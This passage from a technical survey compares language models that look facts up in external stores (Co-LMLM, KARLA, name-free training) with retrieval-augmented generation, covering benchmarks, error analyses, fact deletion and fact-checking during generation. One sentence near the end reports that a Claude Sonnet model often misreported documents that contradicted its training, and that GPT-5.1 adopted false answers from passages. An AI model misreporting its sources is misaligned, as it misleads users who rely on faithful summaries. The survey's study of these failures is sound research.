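| LMLM | 15.6% | 26.6% | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4% | 46.5% | 21.2% | 34.2% |
| Co-LMLM with retrieval disabled | 6.0% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 18.7% |

Co-LMLM's gains over the standard model are far larger than the margins of error, which are at most about three points. The standard model was trained on the same facts but couldn't recall them. On five tests of general language understanding, Co-LMLM averaged 40.6% and the standard model 41.8%. A version trained on a much larger sample of web pages showed no such gap.

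With retrieval disabled, Co-LMLM does slightly worse than the standard model on TriviaQA and PopQA, as expected if the facts are in the store and not in the weights. But its FActScore is still 18.7%, compared with the standard model's 10.0%, so nearly 9 points of the 24-point gain don't depend on retrieval.

Feldman and colleagues don't explain this. One possibility is that a model that has learned fewer specific names and dates writes vaguer biographies, which can score higher on FActScore. The effect isn't consistent. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without the database, the smallest LMLM scored 14.9% and its standard counterpart 10.7%, but the largest LMLM scored 12.8% and its counterpart 14.0%.

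The version of Co-LMLM trained on web pages scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, which Feldman and colleagues describe as in line with GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison needs care because Co-LMLM could draw on 240 million entries from Wikipedia, while the other models answered from their weights alone.

The parameter count also leaves out the store. Feldman and colleagues compressed each key to 240 bytes, so the keys alone take up about 58 gigabytes, roughly 80 times as much as the model's weights at two bytes per parameter. LMLM scored close to Llama 2 7B on FActScore (31.9% against 34.0%), but that comparison has the same weakness because Llama had no database. These results show that a very small model can make good use of a large store, not that its weights hold as much knowledge as a large model's.

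### Where the errors come from

Feldman and colleagues took 100 of the 1,399 PopQA questions about rare entities and examined the answers of the version trained on web pages. It got 55 right and 45 wrong:

| What went wrong | Errors |
|---|---|
| The model looked for the answer, but nothing it retrieved contained it | 32 |
| The model never looked for the answer | 12 |
| The model retrieved the answer but didn't give it | 1 |

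Most errors therefore arise in the search. When asked who directed *The Photo*, Co-LMLM looked up the answer at the right moment but got "Philip Tannura, A.S.C.", a cinematographer, and repeated the name. The memory determined the output, as in the mistaken lookup of Dunholt. Some of these 32 questions were ambiguous. At least five books are called *Rage*, for example, and the model named the author of the wrong one. In other cases, the store may not have contained the fact.

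Bypass can account for at most the other 13 errors, and probably fewer. For example, when asked for the screenwriter of *Mary's Ankle*, Co-LMLM looked up the film's year, genre and director and stated them correctly, but reached its length limit before naming any screenwriter.

An analysis of errors also can't detect a bypass that ends in a correct answer. With retrieval disabled, the model still answered 17.3% of the PopQA questions correctly, so some of its correct answers may not have needed the store. The single case of misuse is more encouraging, because it suggests that Co-LMLM nearly always copies the right text once it has retrieved it, although one sample of 100 short answers can't establish a rate for longer texts.

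Because the model sometimes fails to look facts up, Feldman and colleagues forced a lookup before every answer by adding a fact marker to the end of each question. This fixed 6 of the 12 missing lookups in the sample. Across all 1,399 questions, it corrected 101 answers but made 63 correct answers wrong, raising accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%.

The reported results don't explain why the 63 answers went wrong. A forced query comes before the model has written anything, so it has less context than a mid-sentence query and may find a different entry. The gains were larger on TriviaQA (36.9% to 43.3%) and SimpleQA Verified (21.7% to 27.6%). Co-LMLM evidently hasn't fully learned when to query the store.

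### What the store still doesn't control

After each lookup, Co-LMLM returns to free-form generation, so it can still write a name that differs from the retrieved one. The facts inserted during training are often paraphrases of the words that follow, such as "May 21, 1925" before "21 May 1925", so the model learns to fit a fact to its sentence and isn't required to copy it exactly. Restricting the model to a prefix tree containing only the retrieved name would prevent it from writing a different name, but would also rule out harmless variations.

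The second opening is the similarity threshold. If no key has a similarity of at least 0.7 to the query, the program inserts nothing and the model generates text as it would without a store. Suppose the store has no entry for Ada Lorne's birthplace, and the closest key belongs to a composer from Dunholt. The program would insert "Dunholt" if the similarity were 0.75, but at 0.65 it would insert nothing and the model would generate the name of a town from its weights. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more guesses.

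Those guesses will usually be poor, because the training was designed to keep facts out of the weights. Co-LMLM would therefore lose fewer correct answers by declining to answer than would a model like EDMem, whose weights hold more facts.

Zhao and colleagues argue that LMLM has an advantage here over ordinary models, because a request for something outside the database causes a lookup failure that a system can detect. This holds only when the model attempts a lookup. For the 12 PopQA questions where Co-LMLM never looked for the answer, there would have been no failure to detect.

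### Deleting facts

If a fact exists only in the store, deleting its entry should make the model forget it. Both research groups tested this with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. The model has to forget some of the authors without damage to anything else. TOFU uses a statistical test to compare the resulting model with a reference model that never saw the deleted material. A p-value above 0.05 means there is no statistically significant difference between the two models on the questions to be forgotten.

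Feldman and colleagues added the biographies to Co-LMLM's store, fine-tuned the model on the questions with the facts masked, and then deleted the entries for 5% of the material. Co-LMLM passed the forgetting test with a p-value above 0.05, as LMLM had, and its performance on everything else didn't suffer. NPO, a method that retrains a model to make unwanted answers less likely, also damaged answers the model was supposed to keep.

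This is good evidence that masking works, because a model that had memorised the biographies would have kept answering. But the test is easier than most real deletions. The authors are fictional, so the model can't have read about them elsewhere, and the researchers knew which entries held the facts. Co-LMLM stores a separate entry for every marked passage, so a real person's birthplace might appear in hundreds of entries with different wording, and anyone deleting it would have to find them all.

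The reference model never learned about the forgotten authors and may well guess when asked about them. If it does, a model can also pass the test by guessing in the same way instead of declining to answer.

### Errors in the annotation

This training depends on marking the right words as facts. To check this, Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 790 annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles, and they also checked several of the articles on their own. The annotators had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but just 76.1% of the annotations marked the right words and had both a valid question and a correct answer.

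The errors harm training in different ways. A missed fact stays in the training loss, so the model can memorise it. The most common error, marking something that isn't a fact, teaches the model to look things up at the wrong moment. A question that doesn't match its fact teaches it to search for the wrong thing. Some questions also gave away information from later in the article. One asked what position a scientist held "before becoming a reader", although the text hadn't yet mentioned that promotion. Feldman and colleagues note that such leaks put facts back into the model's weights.

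They also acknowledge that their largest model has only 360 million parameters and that their tests mostly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. Fine-tuning can also cause problems, because the keys are the model's hidden states and further training can change its queries until they no longer match the stored keys. The public release of the model, lil-lab's *CoLMLM-360M-FW*, comes with a ready-made index, which anyone who adapts the model for a new task may have to rebuild.

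### Inserting the name instead of copying it

*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) applied the masked loss to larger models that had already been trained. It fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to query YAGO, a knowledge base with 109 million facts. KARLA has one special token for each of 99 relations, so it can't query a relation that doesn't exist. When it wrote relations as ordinary words instead, up to 11% were not in the knowledge base.

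KARLA also differs from LMLM and Co-LMLM in its last step, because the text that the program inserts becomes part of the sentence. After "Elvis Presley won the", KARLA writes a query for an award, the program inserts "Grammy Award", and the sentence continues. The model never writes the name, so it can't misspell it or replace it with another.

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter version:

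| Model | PopQA (rare entities) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before fine-tuning | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| KARLA | 80.6% | 57.3% |
| KARLA with an empty store | 27.2% | 35.9% |

KARLA's PopQA scores aren't comparable with Co-LMLM's because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names in the questions with Wikipedia titles and gave the model a short description of each entity. They think the descriptions help it choose the right query, but a description such as "French painter" could also contain the answer. Without the descriptions, KARLA scored 66.4%.

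With an empty store, KARLA answers PopQA as well as the original Qwen3 does, so fine-tuning didn't remove what the model had already learned. Yet KARLA follows its store closely even when the store conflicts with that knowledge. Crespin and colleagues gave each of 400 entities all the facts of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might have London's population and area. The 4-billion-parameter KARLA gave the new answer to 96.1% of the questions without any retraining. An ordinary Qwen3 of the same size, with the changed facts in its prompt, gave the new answer 87.3% of the time. For the most popular entities, Qwen3 gave it 77.8% of the time and KARLA 95.6%.

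FILM, which also kept its learned answers, gave the new answer only 54.5% of the time after a simple edit. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but KARLA's result suggests that preventing the model from choosing the final words can be enough to stop its weights from overriding the store, even if the weights still contain the learned answers. Most of KARLA's remaining errors came from querying the wrong relation or choosing the wrong entity.

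This control works only when the lookup succeeds. If the knowledge base has no matching fact, the program inserts a failure token and KARLA answers from its weights. Crespin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees "no longer hold" then. The token still marks where the answer stopped coming from the knowledge base, so a system could use it to warn the reader or withhold the answer.

*Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also keeps an existing model's weights unchanged. It adds trained memory modules and an external store that accepts new facts without retraining. The model therefore retains what it learned earlier, which can conflict with the new facts.

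### Training on text without names

The most drastic way to weaken a model's memory of facts is to remove the names from its training text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced each named entity, such as a person or place, with a placeholder such as PERSON184. An entity keeps the same placeholder throughout a document but gets a new one in the next. The model can then learn how biographies are written without learning facts about particular people. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the evidence with placeholders, then restores the names in the answer.

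Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same text, one with names and one without. At 1.7 billion parameters, removing the names cut accuracy on simple factual statements from 34.7% to 3.9% when the models had no evidence to read. When they could read the evidence, the model trained without names scored higher, at 48.5% against 43.2%. Randomly masking words or shuffling names during training brought little benefit, so the improvement doesn't seem to come merely from making the training text harder.

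The advantage also held when the evidence came from a search and might not contain the answer. On Natural Questions, the model trained without names scored 44.9% and its counterpart 35.7%. In a separate test, where each model decided when to search, the share of answers not supported by the evidence fell from 21.5% to 13.2%. The model trained without names searched more often (56% of the time, compared with 41%), a behaviour that Co-LMLM had only partly learned.

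Placeholders also restrict which names the model can write. If it answers PERSON184, the program can restore only a name that appeared in the question or the evidence. But the software that finds names missed 10–13% of them in the training text, so some real names remained for the model to learn. The software also left dates and numbers unchanged, so the model can still write a year that appears nowhere in its evidence.

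## Comparison with retrieval-augmented generation in open-domain question answering

Cohen and colleagues' models receive their evidence as ordinary text, as in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system fetches passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Researchers often compare RAG with entity memories on open-domain question answering, in which a system gets a question on any subject without an accompanying document.

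RAG uses readable text instead of stored vectors, but like free-form EDMem, it generates its answer token by token. It can still write a name that none of the passages contains.

### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their system works as follows:

1. Before any question arrives, a program cuts Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. An encoder turns each passage z into a vector, d(z), and these vectors form the index.
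2. A second encoder, the other half of the retriever, turns the question x into a vector, q(x).
3. A search program finds the K passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with q(x).
4. The system joins each of these passages to the question and gives the result to BART, the encoder-decoder on which EDMem's design is also based.
5. BART writes the answer, with no restriction on its tokens.

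Each passage gets a weight, calculated much as EaE weights the rows of its table:

p(z | x) = exp(d(z) · q(x)) ÷ Σ exp(d(z′) · q(x)), summing over the K passages kept

EaE uses its weights to blend vectors, whereas RAG uses them to blend predictions. In the version called RAG-Sequence, the probability of an answer y is:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × Π P(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_i₋₁)

The sum runs over the K passages and the product over the tokens of the answer. Suppose the search for Ada Lorne's birthplace returns two passages. The first has a weight of 0.6, and BART assigns "Marrick" a probability of 0.9 given that passage. The second has a weight of 0.4, and BART assigns "Marrick" a probability of 0.2 given that one. The overall probability of "Marrick" is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

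RAG-Token swaps the order of the sum and the product, so the model blends its predictions afresh at every token:

P(y | x) ≈ Π Σ p(z | x) × P(y_i | x, z, y₁, …, y_i₋₁)

RAG-Token lets an answer combine facts from several passages, but it can also combine parts of different names. Suppose two equally weighted passages are about Ann Lee and Anna Leigh, and BART would copy the name from either passage with near certainty. RAG-Sequence gives "Ann Leigh" almost no probability, because neither passage supports the whole name. In RAG-Token, "Ann" gets 0.5 from the first passage. If BART then reads the second passage with "Ann" already written, it might give "Leigh" 0.8, which the passage's weight reduces to 0.4. "Ann Leigh" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

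Lewis and colleagues trained the question encoder and BART on pairs of questions and answers, without telling the system which passage to find. But an earlier project had already trained the retriever to find passages containing the answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. At test time, RAG-Sequence read 50 passages per question and RAG-Token read 15, according to *Appendices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

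### Reading a hundred passages at once

RAG-Sequence can't easily answer a question that needs one fact from each of two passages, because BART reads only one passage at a time. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, moved the blending inside the model. Their method, Fusion-in-Decoder, encodes each passage separately together with the question, joins all the resulting hidden states end to end, and lets the decoder attend to the whole collection as it writes. In the notation of *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024):

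a = D([E(p₁); E(p₂); …; E(p_N)])

Here E is the encoder, D is the decoder, a is the answer, and p₁ to p_N are the passages, each with its title and the question attached. The formula has no passage weights. The decoder's attention determines how much each passage contributes, and the decoder can draw on several passages for a single token.

Encoding passages separately takes less computation because attention compares every token with every other. Encoding 100 passages as one text would take about 100 times as many comparisons. Separate encoding allowed Izacard and Grave to use 100 passages per question. Going from 10 passages to 100 raised accuracy by 6% on TriviaQA and 3.5% on Natural Questions.

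Many later RAG systems are simpler than either design. They paste a few passages into the prompt of an existing language model, with no special training.

### How the two kinds of store differ

The table compares EDMem with the original RAG system.

| | EDMem | RAG |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | One vector for each of a million entities | 21 million passages of text, with a vector for each |
| What reaches the model | A blend of up to 100 entity vectors, added to a hidden state | The words of the passages |
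| What a person can inspect | Which entities had the most weight, but not what their vectors contain | The passages themselves |
| How to update it | Train the affected rows | Edit the text and encode it again |
| Cost of a question | One lookup for each marked name | A search, then reading every passage |
| Restriction on names | None in free-form mode; a shortlist in the other modes | None |

Lewis and colleagues argue that text is easier to read and edit than stored vectors such as EaE's entity embeddings. They tested editing by swapping RAG's whole index and asking who held each of 82 political offices, such as president of Peru, that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 index, RAG named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and the leaders came from different years, accuracy was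 only 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on the index, which could be replaced without retraining the model.

Some memories are easier to read or edit than EDMem's. KBLaM can replace one fact at a time. Co-LMLM stores short texts that the model reads as words, which makes it similar to RAG. The main differences are that Co-LMLM fetches a phrase instead of a passage, and that its training kept those phrases out of the weights.

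Text takes up far more memory than entity vectors. The passage encoder produces 768 numbers per passage, so the index alone holds about 16 billion numbers, compared with 256 million in EaE's table. However, a system that retrieves text doesn't necessarily need more memory than a model that answers from its weights. Izacard and Grave compared a 770-million-parameter Fusion-in-Decoder, using a simple word-matching search, with the 11-billion-parameter T5. They needed roughly the same total memory, and Fusion-in-Decoder answered 44.1% of Natural Questions correctly, against 36.6% for T5.

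Neither design restricts names by default, but a developer could restrict them in RAG with a prefix tree built from the names in the retrieved passages. The tree would work just as EDMem's shortlists do, and fail in the same way whenever the search missed the right name.

### The results of 2022

Zhang and colleagues compare EDMem's scores with the published scores of three systems that retrieve text, including REALM, an earlier model from Google. The EDMem scores are for static entity linking, its most accurate mode.

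| System | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMem | 46.2% | 30.2% | 41.4% |
| REALM | Not reported | 40.4% | 40.7% |
| RAG | 56.8% | 44.5% | 45.2% |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 67.6% | 51.4% | 47.6% |

EDMem narrowly beat REALM on WebQuestions but lost every other comparison, by as much as 21 points. Part of the gap comes from answers that aren't entities, such as dates and numbers, which EDMem handles badly, but these can't explain all of it. About 16% of TriviaQA's answers are not entities. Fusion-in-Decoder scored 67.6% overall, so even if it got all of those right, it must also have got about 61% of the entity answers right, whereas EDMem got only 53.8%. The same calculation for RAG gives 49%, which doesn't show whether RAG was better than EDMem at naming entities.

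These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the kind of store. The systems differ in their base models (BART for RAG, the larger T5 for Fusion-in-Decoder), pretraining and copies of Wikipedia. The retriever was also trained on Natural Questions and TriviaQA to find passages that contain answers. It had no such training on WebQuestions, where EDMem came closest, but EDMem also benefits there because nearly all the answers are entities.

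EDMem answered about 11,000 TriviaQA questions in under a minute in every mode. Fusion-in-Decoder took about 85 minutes on the same GPUs: 29 to load the index, 15 to retrieve passages, and 41 to read them and write the answers.

Loading happens only once, so its time is negligible for a service that runs all day. The remaining 56 minutes are still 57 times as long as EDMem takes in its slowest mode, or about 0.3 seconds per question against 0.005. Much of that time goes toward the last few points of accuracy. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of passages, so using 10 passages instead of 100 would cut the 41 minutes to about four. By Izacard and Grave's figures, Fusion-in-Decoder would lose around 6% on TriviaQA and still be well ahead of EDMem. The 85 minutes are therefore not the minimum time that retrieval requires.

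For longer texts, Zhang and colleagues compared the two systems on entity coverage, again leaving out names that appeared in the input. EDMem used dynamic linking here.

| Task | EDMem | Fusion-in-Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (web search questions) | 28.5% | 32.6% |
| CREAK (explanations of claims) | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| ELI5 (questions from Reddit) | 23.3% | 17.0% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 7.8% | 12.0% |

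Retrieval did better on three of the four tasks, but by smaller margins than on the question sets. The exception was ELI5, perhaps because Wikipedia passages are often irrelevant to open-ended questions from Reddit.

### Retrieval against models trained to look facts up

LMLM and Co-LMLM allow a closer comparison because researchers can, in principle, give the same model either kind of store. Zhao and colleagues did this in 2025 with a 355-million-parameter GPT-2. Their RAG system put the four most relevant Wikipedia articles before the prompt.

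| Model | FActScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 15.2% | 28.4% |
| Plain GPT-2 with RAG | 20.1% | 75.8% |
| LMLM | 23.9% | 58.7% |

LMLM wrote more accurate biographies than RAG, but RAG was much better at completing statements. However, the plain model used in this comparison seems to be the wrong one, because its two scores are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for OpenAI's off-the-shelf GPT-2. The GPT-2 that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same Wikipedia text as LMLM scored 14.4% and 44.9%. RAG was apparently added to a model with different training data from LMLM's.

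Training on Wikipedia hardly changed the FActScore, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain LMLM's lead there. On T-REx, the Wikipedia-trained model starts 16.5 points higher, so RAG's lead might have been even larger with the proper baseline. Zhao and colleagues themselves consider RAG better suited to open-domain questions and to questions that combine several facts, which triples express badly.

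Feldman and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2026. They added RAG to three models with the same 360-million-parameter architecture. Two, Co-LMLM and a standard model, were trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text. The third, SmolLM2, is an off-the-shelf model trained on 4 trillion tokens, over 40 times as many.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA (rare entities) | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
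|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 18.6% | 18.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
| Standard model with RAG | 42.5% | 33.9% | 15.3% | 86.4% |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9% | 50.6% | 21.7% | 54.5% |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8% | 51.8% | 27.8% | 86.5% |
| SmolLM2 with RAG | 52.2% | 36.9% | 17.9% | 86.7% |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison between the two kinds of store. RAG does better on TriviaQA and T-REx, while Co-LMLM does better on rare entities and SimpleQA Verified.

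The gap on TriviaQA may have more to do with when the models search than with what they search. RAG retrieves passages for every question, and when Co-LMLM must also do a lookup every time, it scores 43.3%, matching the standard model with RAG.

T-REx looks like a special case. With RAG, all three models score between 86% and 87% on it, regardless of their scores without RAG. The facts in T-REx come with matching encyclopedia sentences, so a Wikipedia search may often return a sentence that contains the missing word.

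Co-LMLM gets its best score on every test when it uses both stores, though the 1.2-point gain on PopQA is within the margin of error. With RAG, Co-LMLM beats SmolLM2 by about 15 points on PopQA but trails it by 3.4 on TriviaQA. SmolLM2's far larger training set may explain that deficit, because the standard model, trained on the same data as Co-LMLM, trails SmolLM2 by nearly 10 points on TriviaQA when both use RAG.

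The difference between the retrievers is more serious. Co-LMLM's retriever was trained on questions paired with the facts that answer them, which is very close to the test. RAG used BM25, an older method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. When Lewis and colleagues had earlier replaced their trained retriever with BM25, RAG-Sequence's score fell from 55.8% to 44.1% on TriviaQA and from 44.0% to 31.8% on Natural Questions. BM25 did slightly better than the trained retriever at checking factual claims, perhaps because such claims are full of names, so using it may hurt RAG less on PopQA.

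RAG also used an older source than Co-LMLM. It supplied four 100-word passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while Co-LMLM's store came from a newer copy, which would favour Co-LMLM on any question about something later than 2018. With a stronger retriever, a newer copy and more passages, RAG could well win some of the comparisons it lost. The results do show that a tiny model with a store of short facts can beat a basic RAG system on obscure entities, and that adding RAG still improves such a model.

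### How RAG systems still give false answers

The simplest failure is a search that misses the answer. In Natural Questions, when no retrieved passage contained the answer, Lewis and colleagues' system fell back on its weights, as in free-form EDMem, and was right 11.8% of the time. They present this as an advantage over systems that can only copy words from a passage, which would score zero. However, their system had no training in declining to answer, so it answered the other 88% or so incorrectly.

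A passage can also be relevant without containing enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. In one example, the question is which country Ali lives in. The passage "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because he might live in Paris, Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

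"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether a context contained enough information to answer a question. The model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It then labeled contexts from three question sets, including Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts. In Musique, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the passages came with the question set.

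Ideally, a model would decline more often when its passages are insufficient. The models that Joren and colleagues tested, all from 2024, often gave a wrong answer instead. Supplying passages also made them less willing to decline in general:

| Model | Declined without passages | Declined with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

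Some of this drop is desirable, because the passages let the models answer more questions correctly. Gemini probably declined every question because of the prompt's wording, so its figure is a poor measure of its knowledge. Still, Joren and colleagues suspect that any context, even if unhelpful, makes a model more confident.

Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the best models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passage gave one fact and the model already knew the other. For example, one passage listed a film's actresses, and the model had to know which of them had appeared in a particular television series.

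Joren and colleagues therefore trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the language model's stated confidence and the sufficiency label. The system declines to answer when the predicted risk is too high. For Gemma 2 27B on HotPotQA, another set of multi-step questions, this raised accuracy on the questions it answered by more than 10% at some settings. On Musique, it gave Gemma no improvement over confidence alone. Fine-tuning models on examples with the answer "I don't know" was less successful, and the fine-tuned models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

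Zhao and colleagues found that irrelevant passages distracted small models, and adding more passages doesn't always help. RAG-Sequence kept improving as Lewis and colleagues gave it more passages, but RAG-Token did best with 10. Fusion-in-Decoder benefited from 100, perhaps because Izacard and Grave trained it with that many and it could learn to ignore most of them.

Finally, a model can go beyond a passage it has read. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers even where the context was sufficient, and concluded that better retrieval alone can't solve the problem. Lewis and colleagues show how this can happen. They had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, and calculated how much each retrieved passage contributed to each token. A passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* dominated when the model wrote "Sun", but no passage stood out for the rest of the title. BART alone,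 given only "The Sun", also completed the title correctly, which indicates that RAG-Token drew the rest from its weights.

In this case, the model's weights produced the correct title. If the passage had named an obscure book whose title starts like a famous one, the model could have generated the famous title in the same way. This is a bypass like those in EDMem, and readers couldn't detect it from a list of retrieved passages.

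Newer models with web search make far fewer mistakes on short factual questions. Their results on SimpleQA Verified are nearly perfect, so missed passages and distraction must both be rare there. They are less dependable when given a document, and can fail in opposite ways. GPT-5.1 often adopted the false answers in Lai and Huang's passages, whereas in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Claude Sonnet often misreported documents that contradicted what it had learned.

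### Checking facts during generation

All the systems so far retrieve first and then trust the model to write. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, describe a method called Ewe that checks the text while the model is still writing it. (This is a different group from the one that compressed DeepSeek's Engram tables.) Ewe works with an existing model, in their tests Llama 3.1:

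1. It retrieves passages for the question. The model processes each one separately and stores its attention keys and values as one unit of a small working memory.
2. The model writes a sentence, using the memory through attention.
3. Ewe pauses and searches again, with the question and the new sentence as the query, and adds relevant passages to the memory.
4. At set intervals, a fact-checking program splits the latest sentence into claims, looks up each claim on Google and judges whether the results support it.
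5. If a claim is false, Ewe puts the correct information in the memory, deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.

In one example, the model writes that the bird of paradise, a house plant, prefers dry air. The check finds a source that recommends 60–70% humidity. That source goes into the memory before the model tries again. New units in the memory replace the oldest ones.

The units don't interact with one another. In each layer, the model computes attention once for each unit joined to the text so far, and once for the text alone. It then averages the results:

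h = Σ α_i h_i ÷ Σ α_i, summing over the k units and the text alone

Here h_i is the result for unit i, and α_i is the denominator of that unit's softmax. The denominator is larger when the unit matches the current text better, so a relevant unit gets more weight, as a relevant fact does in KBLaM. Ewe can also replace one unit without processing the others again.

Chen and colleagues tested Ewe on four sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. They scored the answers with VeriScore, which splits a text into claims and checks them against Google results. Its F1 score combines the share of claims that are supported with a measure of whether the answer contains enough of them. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama:

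| Prompts | Model alone | With ordinary retrieval | With Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 43.8 | 49.7 |

Ewe beat ordinary retrieval by 1 to 6 points. GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually rated the plain model's answers more helpful than those written with ordinary retrieval, but rated Ewe's about as helpful as the plain model's. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Ewe's gain over retrieval was less than 2 points on every dataset. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models are worse at using the corrections.

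Ewe's gain over ordinary retrieval depends heavily on how strong the retrieval baseline is. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Chen and colleagues reported LongFact scores of 64.6 for ordinary retrieval and 70.7 for Ewe. Both scores are higher in the later version, but ordinary retrieval improved more, which cut Ewe's lead from 6.1 points to 3.2.

The evaluation is also partly circular because Ewe's fact-checker is adapted from VeriScore. A system that rewrites whatever VeriScore rejects will score well on VeriScore, even where VeriScore is wrong. To test for this, Chen and colleagues asked people to judge individual sentences. Their agreement with VeriScore, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for Ewe's sentences and 0.61 for those written with ordinary retrieval, so the metric was no less reliable on Ewe's output. But the test used only 95 judgements and did not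 measure how many false claims each system made.

Ewe's rewriting is also free-form, so a correction in the memory makes a false claim less likely but can't rule it out. The January 2025 version rewrote a rejected sentence only once, and the new sentence wasn't always better. Chen and colleagues also tried telling the model which false statements to avoid, but the model sometimes repeated the false statement and added a note that it might not be accurate. Supplying the passages that refuted the claim worked better.

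Precision fell when Chen and colleagues increased the number of memory units, probably because old passages stayed in the memory after the text had moved on to another point.

Checking every claim is slow. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that running VeriScore on an average finished response, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, requires about 60 calls to models and search engines and takes around 100 seconds. Ewe makes similar checks while it writes, and rewriting each rejected sentence takes more time. Chen and colleagues found that checking only when the model gave its words low probability could match or beat checking at fixed intervals, with fewer checks. However, a model that is confidently wrong about a name would not trigger a check.
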